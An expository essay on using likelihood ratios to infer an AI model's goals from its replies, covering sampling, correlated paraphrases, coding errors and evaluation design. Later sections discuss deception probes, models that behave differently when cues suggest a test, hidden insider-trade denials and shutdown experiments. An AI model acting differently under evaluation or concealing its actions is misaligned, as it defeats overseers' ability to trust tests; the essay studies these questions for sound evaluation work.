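A likelihood ratio between two fully specified hypotheses needs no correction for repeated checking. If hypothesis A is true, the probability that the ratio ever favours hypothesis B by k to 1 or more is at most 1/k.

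To prove the bound, suppose the observer stops as soon as the likelihood ratio of B to A reaches k. Every sequence of replies that ends this way is at least k times as probable under B as under A. The total probability of these sequences under A is therefore at most 1/k of their total under B. The total under B is at most 1, so the total under A is at most 1/k.

D. Kerridge published a version of this result in terms of posterior probabilities in 1963. Fowlie (2021) proves it in *Derivation of Kerridge's law* and sums up the implication as "you cannot sample to a foregone conclusion." A supporter of hypothesis B could plan to continue until the ratio favours B by 19 to 1, but if A is true, the supporter will most likely never stop. At .7 against .3, the chance of ever reaching that ratio is 3.4%, below the limit of 1/19, or 5.3%.

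The blogger and philosopher Alexander Pruss (2012) notes that Royall's book also proves the bound, in a slightly different form. He adds that if the experiments become less and less discriminating, belief in the true hypothesis may never approach certainty, but it is never guaranteed to fall to zero either. An observer with the right likelihoods may therefore learn too little from a long run of weakly discriminating cases, but is unlikely to become strongly convinced of a false hypothesis.

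Having more than one false hypothesis gives the observer more ways to be misled. If four of the five target hypotheses are false, the chance that at least one of them ever beats the true one by 20 to 1 could be as high as 4/20, or 20%. To keep that chance to 5%, the observer needs a threshold of 80 to 1. For the landlord requests, separating user interest from developer values then takes about 173 cases instead of 118.

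### Why a hundred replies may count as eighteen

The bound holds only if the likelihoods are right for the whole sequence of replies, and they are wrong if ten identical replies are counted as ten independent observations. For example, if a model always repeats its first reply, and that reply has a .3 probability of including a warning under the true hypothesis and .7 under its rival, then three in ten studies that count ten replies this way will get a likelihood ratio of about 4,800 to 1 for the false hypothesis. Under the bound, that should happen in at most one study in 4,800.

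Paraphrases cause a milder form of the same problem. Ten wordings of the landlord request all depend on whether the model knows that tenants owe notice, and on anything else peculiar to that scenario. Statisticians measure such overlap by the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups instead of within them. If ρ is 0, replies to paraphrases of one scenario are no more alike than replies to different scenarios. If ρ is 1, they are always the same. With m replies per scenario, a standard correction from survey sampling is

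design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of cases = number of replies / design effect

Ten scenarios with ten paraphrases each give 100 replies. If ρ is .5, the design effect is 5.5 and the replies are worth about 18 independent cases. Adding paraphrases barely helps, because each scenario is worth at most 1/ρ independent cases, or two here, no matter how many paraphrases it has.

Correlations in studies of language models vary widely, and even a small one matters when there are many replies per item.

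| Study | Replies per item | Correlation | Nominal number | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 | .50 to .93 | 10 per item | 1.07 to 1.81 per item |
| Żatuchin | 20 | .258 | 2,400 | 407 |
| *AMEL* | about 133 | .066 | 8,387 | about 870 |

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models repeatedly judge whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. The figures in the table come from a set of 150 answers, about half of them right. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers, and *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages in a conversation affect models' judgements. None of these tasks involves filling gaps in instructions, so an observer would have to estimate ρ again for letters to landlords.

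The design effect adjusts a variance, and Kaur warns that putting the effective number of cases into a likelihood is only a rough approximation. A better method, which Zhang and Martinez use for their judges, lets each item have its own rate and averages over the possible rates. Suppose the probability of a warning is .7 under one hypothesis and .3 under the other, with a ρ of .5. The first warning from a scenario then gives a likelihood ratio of 2.33. That warning raises the probability of a second to .85 and .65, so the second multiplies the ratio by only 1.31. Ten warnings out of ten give a ratio of 5.8 to 1, compared with 4,800 to 1 if the warnings were independent.

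By this method, ten paraphrases of one scenario count as about 1.9 separate cases on average, close to the 1.8 from the simpler formula. An observer who wanted to reach 100 to 1 could use 14 scenarios with one reply each, or eight scenarios with ten replies each. The second plan needs six fewer scenarios but 66 more replies, which may be better when good scenarios are hard to write.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, doesn't solve the problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting the temperature to zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1. This removes the variance between repeated answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce. Lowering the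 temperature can also change the average score. Miller recommends leaving the temperature alone unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting.

### What would make cases independent

Two cases are independent only if, under a given target hypothesis, knowing the reply to one doesn't help predict the reply to the other. Different wordings of one scenario fail this test. Letters to a landlord, a gym and a phone company are probably better, but all three involve a contract with a notice period, so a model that never takes notice periods into account will leave out the warning about them in all three cases.

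A good set of cases would therefore vary in subject, gap and wording. One request might leave out the tone of a eulogy, another might leave open whether to fix a second bug in a program, and another might contain two instructions with no stated priority. Deriving a separate prediction from each hypothesis for every case is more work than rewording one request, but the variety makes it less likely that a single mistaken assumption, such as one about what the model knows about leases, affects every prediction in the same way.

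The replies are unlikely to be completely independent, since one model with one set of habits writes them all. An observer can at least make the scenario the unit of analysis, as *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) does for short scenarios about cultural values. Miller found that the standard error on a reading-comprehension test was about three times as large after allowing for questions that shared a passage.

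In a study with only eight or 14 scenarios, the method used to calculate an interval for a model's score matters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated tests with groups of related questions and compared several such methods. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups directly produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should across different sample sizes.

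Counting trials is also harder when the observer adapts each question to the last answer. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred probes, and calls miscounting the probes the most likely way to misuse the calculation. The observer can still get evidence from each reply by calculating its probability given the conversation so far, but such probabilities are hard to estimate.

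### Choosing the next request

An observer with several candidate requests can choose between them by expected information, which is how much the result will, on average, reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Dennis Lindley introduced this measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) and applied it to experiments whose purpose is "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision.

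To calculate the expected information, the observer first blends the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by its hypothesis's current probability. For each hypothesis, the observer then assumes it is true and finds the average weight of evidence for its prediction over the blend. The expected information is the average of these figures, weighted by the same probabilities.

Suppose earlier replies have left only the user-interest and developer-values hypotheses, at even odds. Another ordinary landlord request would provide an expected 0.03 decibans of information. Suppose a tenant instead writes, "I know that leaving on Friday will cost me two months' rent. I've decided. Just write the note." The probability that the model tries to change the tenant's mind might be .7 under the user-interest hypothesis but only .2 under the developer-values hypothesis, since under the published rules the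 model should respect the decision. (Both figures are invented.) The average probability is .45, and the expected information is 0.58 decibans, about 20 times as much as from the ordinary request. If the user-interest hypothesis is true, six independent requests like the tenant's would typically be enough to reach odds of 20 to 1, compared with 118 ordinary requests.

The best request depends on what the observer already believes, because Lindley's measure includes the prior probabilities. Once the observer is 95% sure of user interest, the same request has an expected yield of only 0.11 decibans. A different request that tests the strongest remaining rival hypothesis may then be more useful.

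An observer can choose each request based on earlier replies without breaking the bound on misleading evidence, as long as the predictions for each request are fixed before its reply arrives. But the requests that look most informative are the ones with the most extreme predictions, and some of those predictions will be extreme because the observer guessed badly. I would measure the predictions for the top few requests with prompted models or model organisms before relying on them.

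### What to fix before looking at replies

Many of the numbers in this kind of study are matters of judgement, and it is easy to adjust a judgement after seeing which way the replies lean. Kaur recommends that evaluators register the behaviours, rates, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. For a study of gap-filling, that means writing down at least the following:

- the target hypotheses, including the name of the judge for any approval hypothesis
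- the probability each hypothesis gives to each type of completion, for every request, and where those probabilities came from
- the rule for sorting replies into types, including what happens to refusals, clarifying questions and replies that fit no type
- the requests, or the procedure for choosing and ordering them
- the number of replies per scenario and the correlation assumed between them
- the ratio at which the study will stop, and the maximum number of cases if it never gets there
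- the exact version of the model and its settings

The required ratio can be based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator therefore needs evidence of 100 to 1 in favour of safety before allowing the release. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with routine letters could reasonably accept a lower ratio.

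Setting a plan in advance doesn't rule out correcting mistakes. Żatuchin settled the prompts, the repeated sampling and the rule for coding replies before collecting any data. He then found, during collection, that the first 600 calls to OpenAI's model had gone through a channel that didn't support web search, which the study required. He collected those replies again before analyzing the data, and reported the change. Readers can judge a correction like that because the reason for it didn't depend on the model's answers.

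## When does a large likelihood ratio mislead?

A study can follow its plan exactly and still report a ratio of several million to one in favour of a false hypothesis. The 1/k bound on misleading evidence doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that one of the hypotheses being compared is true and that its probabilities are right.

### A model with two targets

Suppose an observer has written 20 independent requests in which a warning would serve the user's interests but leaving it out would win the user's approval. The probability of a warning on each request is .9 under the user-interest hypothesis and .1 under the approval hypothesis. The model fits neither hypothesis, because it includes the warning in 70% of cases and leaves it out in the other 30%.

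A typical result is 14 warnings and 6 omissions. Each warning multiplies the ratio for user interest by 9 and each omission divides it by 9, so the ratio is 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1. It passes a million in 61% of such studies. After 70 warnings in 100 cases, the ratio would be about 10³⁸.

That ratio correctly compares the two hypotheses, since .9 was a far better forecast than .1. But a reader who concluded from it that the model serves the user's interests would be wrong about three letters in ten.

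The observer can catch the problem by testing *absolute fit*, which is whether results like these would be likely if a hypothesis were true. If the probability of a warning were .9, as the winning hypothesis predicts, the chance of 14 or fewer warnings in 20 would be about 1%. With 70 warnings in 100, the count is nearly seven standard deviations below the prediction. So the winning hypothesis also fails the test, though much less badly than its rival.

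*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) includes a check of this kind. It fits a compact model of how language models sample evidence and reach a choice, and reports that the fitted model reproduces the behaviour. The paper calls its explanations behavioural because a good fit doesn't establish what produced the behaviour.

Another remedy is to add a mixed hypothesis to the comparison, one in which every warning rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely. This hypothesis is favoured over pure user interest by 5.4 to 1 after 14 warnings in 20, and by about 540,000 to 1 after 70 in 100. But after 18 warnings in 20, pure user interest would be favoured by 6 to 1, because the mixed hypothesis spreads its probability over all the rates, including many that fit that result poorly.

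An overall rate of 70% can also hide a pattern. Suppose 14 of the requests concerned contracts and six concerned family matters, and the model gave a warning in every contract case and no family case. The likelihood ratio is then about 7,750 to 1 in favor of a context-dependent hypothesis, with a separate unknown rate for each subject, over a single unknown rate. But the observer has to choose the subjects before reading the replies, because there are 38,760 ways to divide 20 requests into groups of 14 and six, and one of them will always separate the replies with warnings from those without.

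If the model has mixed targets, the observer will probably want to know how large each share is. Twenty cases leave this very uncertain. From 14 warnings and no prior preference for any rate, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. To place a 70% share within 10 percentage points, the observer needs

1.96² × .7 × .3 / .1² ≈ 81 cases

These have to be clean cases, in which each target always produces its own completion. If each target produces the other's completion one time in ten, a 70% share shows up as warnings 66% of the time, and the number needed rises to about 135. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian methods to yes-or-no scores like these, such as whether an output is harmful.

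### An assumption that fails in every case

A hypothesis can fit the replies well and still be false if an auxiliary assumption is wrong. The predictions about warnings depended on the model knowing that tenants owe notice. If it doesn't, a model that serves tenants as well as it can might give a warning in only 10% of cases, the rate the approval hypothesis predicts. Two warnings in 20 replies would then favour the approval hypothesis by 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, to 1, and that hypothesis would also pass a test of absolute fit.

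The observer can guard against this by giving the doubtful assumption a probability. If there is a 10% chance that the model doesn't know about notice, any set of replies is at least a tenth as probable under the user-interest hypothesis as under the approval hypothesis. The ratio for approval then can't exceed 10 to 1, however many letters the observer reads. With a 1% chance, the limit is 100 to 1.

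Anyone who reports a ratio in the millions is therefore claiming to be almost certain of every assumption all the cases share. Asking the model separately how much notice tenants must give could raise the limit on the ratio more than hundreds of extra letters would.

### Is behaviour enough?

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes a general argument from this difficulty by contrasting language models with people. Decades of research have narrowed the plausible explanations of human behaviour, and psychologists understand the side factors that affect performance, such as attention, motivation and working memory limits.

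Researchers have only weak priors about the strategies that training produces in language models. They also have a poor understanding of side factors such as sensitivity to prompt format and quirks in how models split text into tokens. The paper concludes that behaviour systematically fails to settle which hypothesis is true, and that evidence from a model's internals can distinguish between hypotheses when behaviour cannot.

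An invented example shows how a side factor can have this effect. Suppose some prompt layouts encourage warnings and others discourage them:

| Target | Layout encourages warnings | Layout discourages warnings |
|---|---|---|
| User's interests | 90% | 50% |
| User's approval | 50% | 10% |

An observer collects 100 letters in one layout and finds warnings in 50 of them. If the observer has no idea which kind of layout it is, the likelihood ratio is very close to 1, and another thousand letters in the same layout wouldn't change that. But if the observer switched to a layout of the other kind, a rise to 90% would point to user interest, and a fall to 10% would point to approval.

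Knowing little about side factors is a strong reason to vary them, but it doesn't make behaviour useless as evidence. Weak priors are a separate problem. They don't change the likelihood ratio between two stated hypotheses, but they make it harder to dismiss hypotheses that nobody has stated.

The ICML argument also concerns claims about the representations and computations behind a model's performance. A target hypothesis claims less, so behaviour may be enough to support it even when the mechanism is unknown. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans* (2026) compares models' choices with human ones and notes that different behaviour implies a different mechanism, but similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared one. Other theories may predict the same choices, and the paper says researchers will probably need evidence from models' internals to identify the process behind them.

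### What a reading of the internals means

A reading of a model's internal activity needs a probability under each hypothesis, like any other observation. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model from its internal activity. Suppose a probe for deception gives a positive reading for 95% of deceptive replies and 5% of ordinary honest ones. A positive reading then favours deception over ordinary honesty by 19 to 1. But if the probe also gives a positive reading for 80% of jokes, and the reply might be a joke, the reading favours deception over joking by only about 1.2 to 1.

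In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this sort on two published probes. The tests used honest examples with the surface features of deception, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line. The probes often classified these as deceptive.

To measure a probe's error rates, researchers need examples they can already label with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough such examples of strategic deception. Labelling a reply as strategic deception requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. That claim is difficult to support, and the facts about current models may not settle whether it is true. Training a model organism to deceive doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to show that the organism has the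 intended beliefs and goals and isn't just responding to a cue.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the same dependence for beliefs. An earlier truth probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Even a probe that passes such tests might be tracking what experts widely believe instead of what the model believes.

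Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can separate belief from *acceptance*, which means treating something as settled in order to act, without necessarily believing it. A model writing a letter for a tenant might accept that the tenant has agreed a date with the landlord, because the letter needs a date. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing what is at stake and seeing whether the agent still relies on the claim. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine internal tools with severe tests of behaviour across many contexts.

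Complete access to a network's internals can also leave several explanations that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of a simple logical task. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the tests for matching the network's causal structure. These networks were tiny, so we can't infer how often this happens in a language model.

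I think evidence from a model's internals is most useful when the rival hypotheses fit its behaviour equally well and someone has already checked the interpretation of those internals against behaviour. Kwon's study of birdhouses and feedback made part of this check by showing that adjusting the models' internal activity changed how often they gave unwanted advice. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also treats explaining a model and evaluating it as fundamentally connected.

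### Mistakes in coding the replies

Mistakes in sorting the replies into types limit how large the ratio from one reply can be. Suppose a warning has a probability of .99 under user interest and .01 under approval, a true ratio of 99, and the coder misclassifies 10% of replies at random. The probability that the coder records a warning is then

under user interest: .99 × .9 + .01 × .1 = .892

under approval: .01 × .9 + .99 × .1 = .108

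The ratio for a recorded warning is .892/.108, or about 8. Even if a warning had probability 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, the ratio could not exceed .9/.1, or 9.

Coding errors distort the ratio more when the completion is rare, because false alarms start to outnumber real cases. Praise for the tenant, with probabilities of .35 and .05, had a ratio of 7, which falls to 2.7 with this coder. If the probabilities were .01 and .001, the ratio would fall from 10 to 1.07.

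An observer who ignores coding errors can get a huge likelihood ratio for the wrong hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis predicts praise in one letter in 1,000, its rival predicts it in one in ten, and the first is true, but the coder wrongly records praise in about ten of 100 letters. Taken at face value, those records favour the false hypothesis by roughly 10¹⁶ to 1. When the likelihoods include the coder's error rate, the same records favour the true hypothesis by about 12 to 1.

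The way replies are scored can determine which hypothesis a large likelihood ratio favors. Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same replies from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged them and whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. If one hypothesis predicted 4% and another 13%, then with 1,000 independent replies, the choice of scoring method could produce a ratio above 10²⁰ in favor of either hypothesis.

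An observer should therefore hand-check a sample of the codes and include the measured error rates in the likelihoods. Agreement between coders isn't enough. DeceptionBench, a set of tests for deception, had a reported 97.1% agreement with human judgements, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts a judge would need to decide whether a reply was deceptive.

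### Hypotheses that agree on every test

Some hypotheses give the same probabilities to everything a tester can observe. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a result about this in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* for models that respond to signs of being tested. A sign might be a standard phrase in the instructions, a regular format or the kind of request. The model's behaviour only has to depend on something that is more common in tests than elsewhere, even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

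The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes the model in a limited set of conversations, not in every possible one.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour can depend on signs of testing.
- Two hypotheses agree on all the tested conversations but disagree on others.

Under these assumptions, no test limited to those conversations can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of a conversation depends on what the tester sends and how likely the model is to give each reply. The tester sends the same messages whichever hypothesis is true, and by assumption the model's replies have the same probabilities too. So every possible set of results is equally probable under both hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

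Suppose one hypothesis is that a model warns tenants about notice in 90% of all letters, and another is that it does so in 90% of letters in tests but only 10% in ordinary use. In a test, a warning gives a likelihood ratio of .9/.9 and an omission gives .1/.1, so the ratio is still 1 after 1,000 test letters. If each letter had instead given a ratio of 1.02 in favour of one hypothesis, 233 independent letters would have been enough for a ratio of 100.

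A reader who started at odds of 19 to 1 against the test-dependent hypothesis should therefore still be at 19 to 1. But the same letters, about 900 of which contain warnings, would favour "warns 90% of the time" over "warns 10% of the time" by 9⁸⁰⁰ to 1. A report that compared only those two hypotheses would give this huge ratio and omit the test-dependent hypothesis, which the tests gave no evidence for or against.

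If every test shares a feature, the tests can't show whether an agent's behavior depends on that feature, whatever the reason for the dependence. Santos-Grueiro imagines an agent that has to avoid lava in 1,000 test layouts where the bridge always has visible guardrails. An agent that is always careful will pass, but so will one that needs the rails to find its way and one that takes risky shortcuts when there are no rails. Only layouts without rails could separate the careful agent from the other two.

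More data of the same kind can't help, but data of a different kind might. The contrastive study of reward-seeking, for instance, changed what the models believed instead of collecting more replies under the same beliefs. A tester can also make tests more like ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between the two:

largest difference in probability ≤ √(2 × information)

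Here, information means how much the input reveals, on average, about whether the model is in a test, measured with natural logarithms. If the input reveals 0.005 units (about 0.02 decibans), the probability of any type of reply can differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and ordinary use. That limit is reassuring for letters to landlords, but less so for rare and dangerous behaviour. The information is also hard to measure, because a classifier that can't tell tests from ordinary requests may have missed a difference.

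### What the theorem leaves open

The proof depends mostly on the third assumption, that the hypotheses agree on everything tested. We therefore can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a particular model is to behave one way in tests and another way elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, and explicitly does not claim that good behaviour implies deception or that testing is useless. We can still use tests to find failures and to estimate how a model behaves under the conditions they cover.

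Santos-Grueiro says that ordinary training methods can produce a model with a separate pattern of behaviour for tests. This is a reply to the objection that a model is unlikely to learn a separate pattern because training favours simple ones. It shows that we can't dismiss the possibility just because training favours simplicity, but it isn't evidence that developers produce such models by accident.

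The result would also not hold for models too limited to respond to context, but language models can do this. Santos-Grueiro suggests looking for evidence beyond inputs and outputs, but accepts that nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature corresponds to robustly good behaviour.

### Does a target imply a motive?

A large ratio can also mislead readers who take it as evidence of what a model wants. Summerfield and colleagues object that studies of scheming describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when the results don't support such words. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without revealing anything about their own beliefs.

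They also suggest a control experiment in which the experimenter tells a model to recommend dessert A but also informs it that dessert B is better. Nobody will be alarmed if the model wavers between the two. Yet many shutdown experiments also give a model conflicting instructions, only with a more frightening story. If a model wavered equally often in both experiments, the wavering would be no evidence for a survival drive over ordinary confusion about instructions.

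Gupta and colleagues distinguish claims about what a model does, what effects its behaviour has and why it behaves that way. They argue that claims about intent are claims about why a model behaves as it does, so supporting them requires interventions and tests of other explanations. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless examples of unpopular aesthetic preferences, a judging program scored 5.9% of its coherent replies as misaligned. A similar rate after training on harmful material would therefore be weak evidence that the material had given the model a harmful aim.

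Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a related example of a program that flips two coins. One coin decides whether the program announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program says it will make the trade and conceal it, although nothing in the program chooses statements for their effect on anyone.

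Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false statement. A model that has made an illegal trade can protect its gains by denying it, but a model that hasn't made one gains nothing by confessing. If a model denied 60% of the illegal trades it had made and falsely confessed to 60% of those it hadn't, it would simply be unreliable. If it falsely confessed only 5% of the time, the advantage of misleading people would better explain its denials. Even then, he argues, the prompt or the training data might have supplied the strategy, so the result wouldn't show that the model had come up with it independently.

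Some researchers reply that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring and other precautions, but they object to describing uncertain evidence as settled.

A target hypothesis avoids part of the criticism because it only has to predict behaviour. Chalmers takes a similar approach in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way *interpretivism*, a theory of belief based on patterns in behaviour, defines belief itself. He uses this definition only to fix the meaning of a new term. We can then say that a model quasi-desires the user's welfare without taking a position on whether it has real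 desires.

Behaviour can still separate hypotheses that sound like claims about motives if they predict different behaviour. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit becomes the better explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest testing language models in a similar way, by changing the prompt.

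A hypothesis that avoids talk of motives still needs controls. "The model behaves as if it serves the user's interests" has to predict replies better than "the model follows instructions" or "the model is playing a helpful character". If all the landlord letters came from a prompt that cast the model as a caring housing adviser, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of user interest might hold only for that role. Before relying on the ratio elsewhere, an observer would need to see what the same model writes when a prompt casts it as the landlord's agent.
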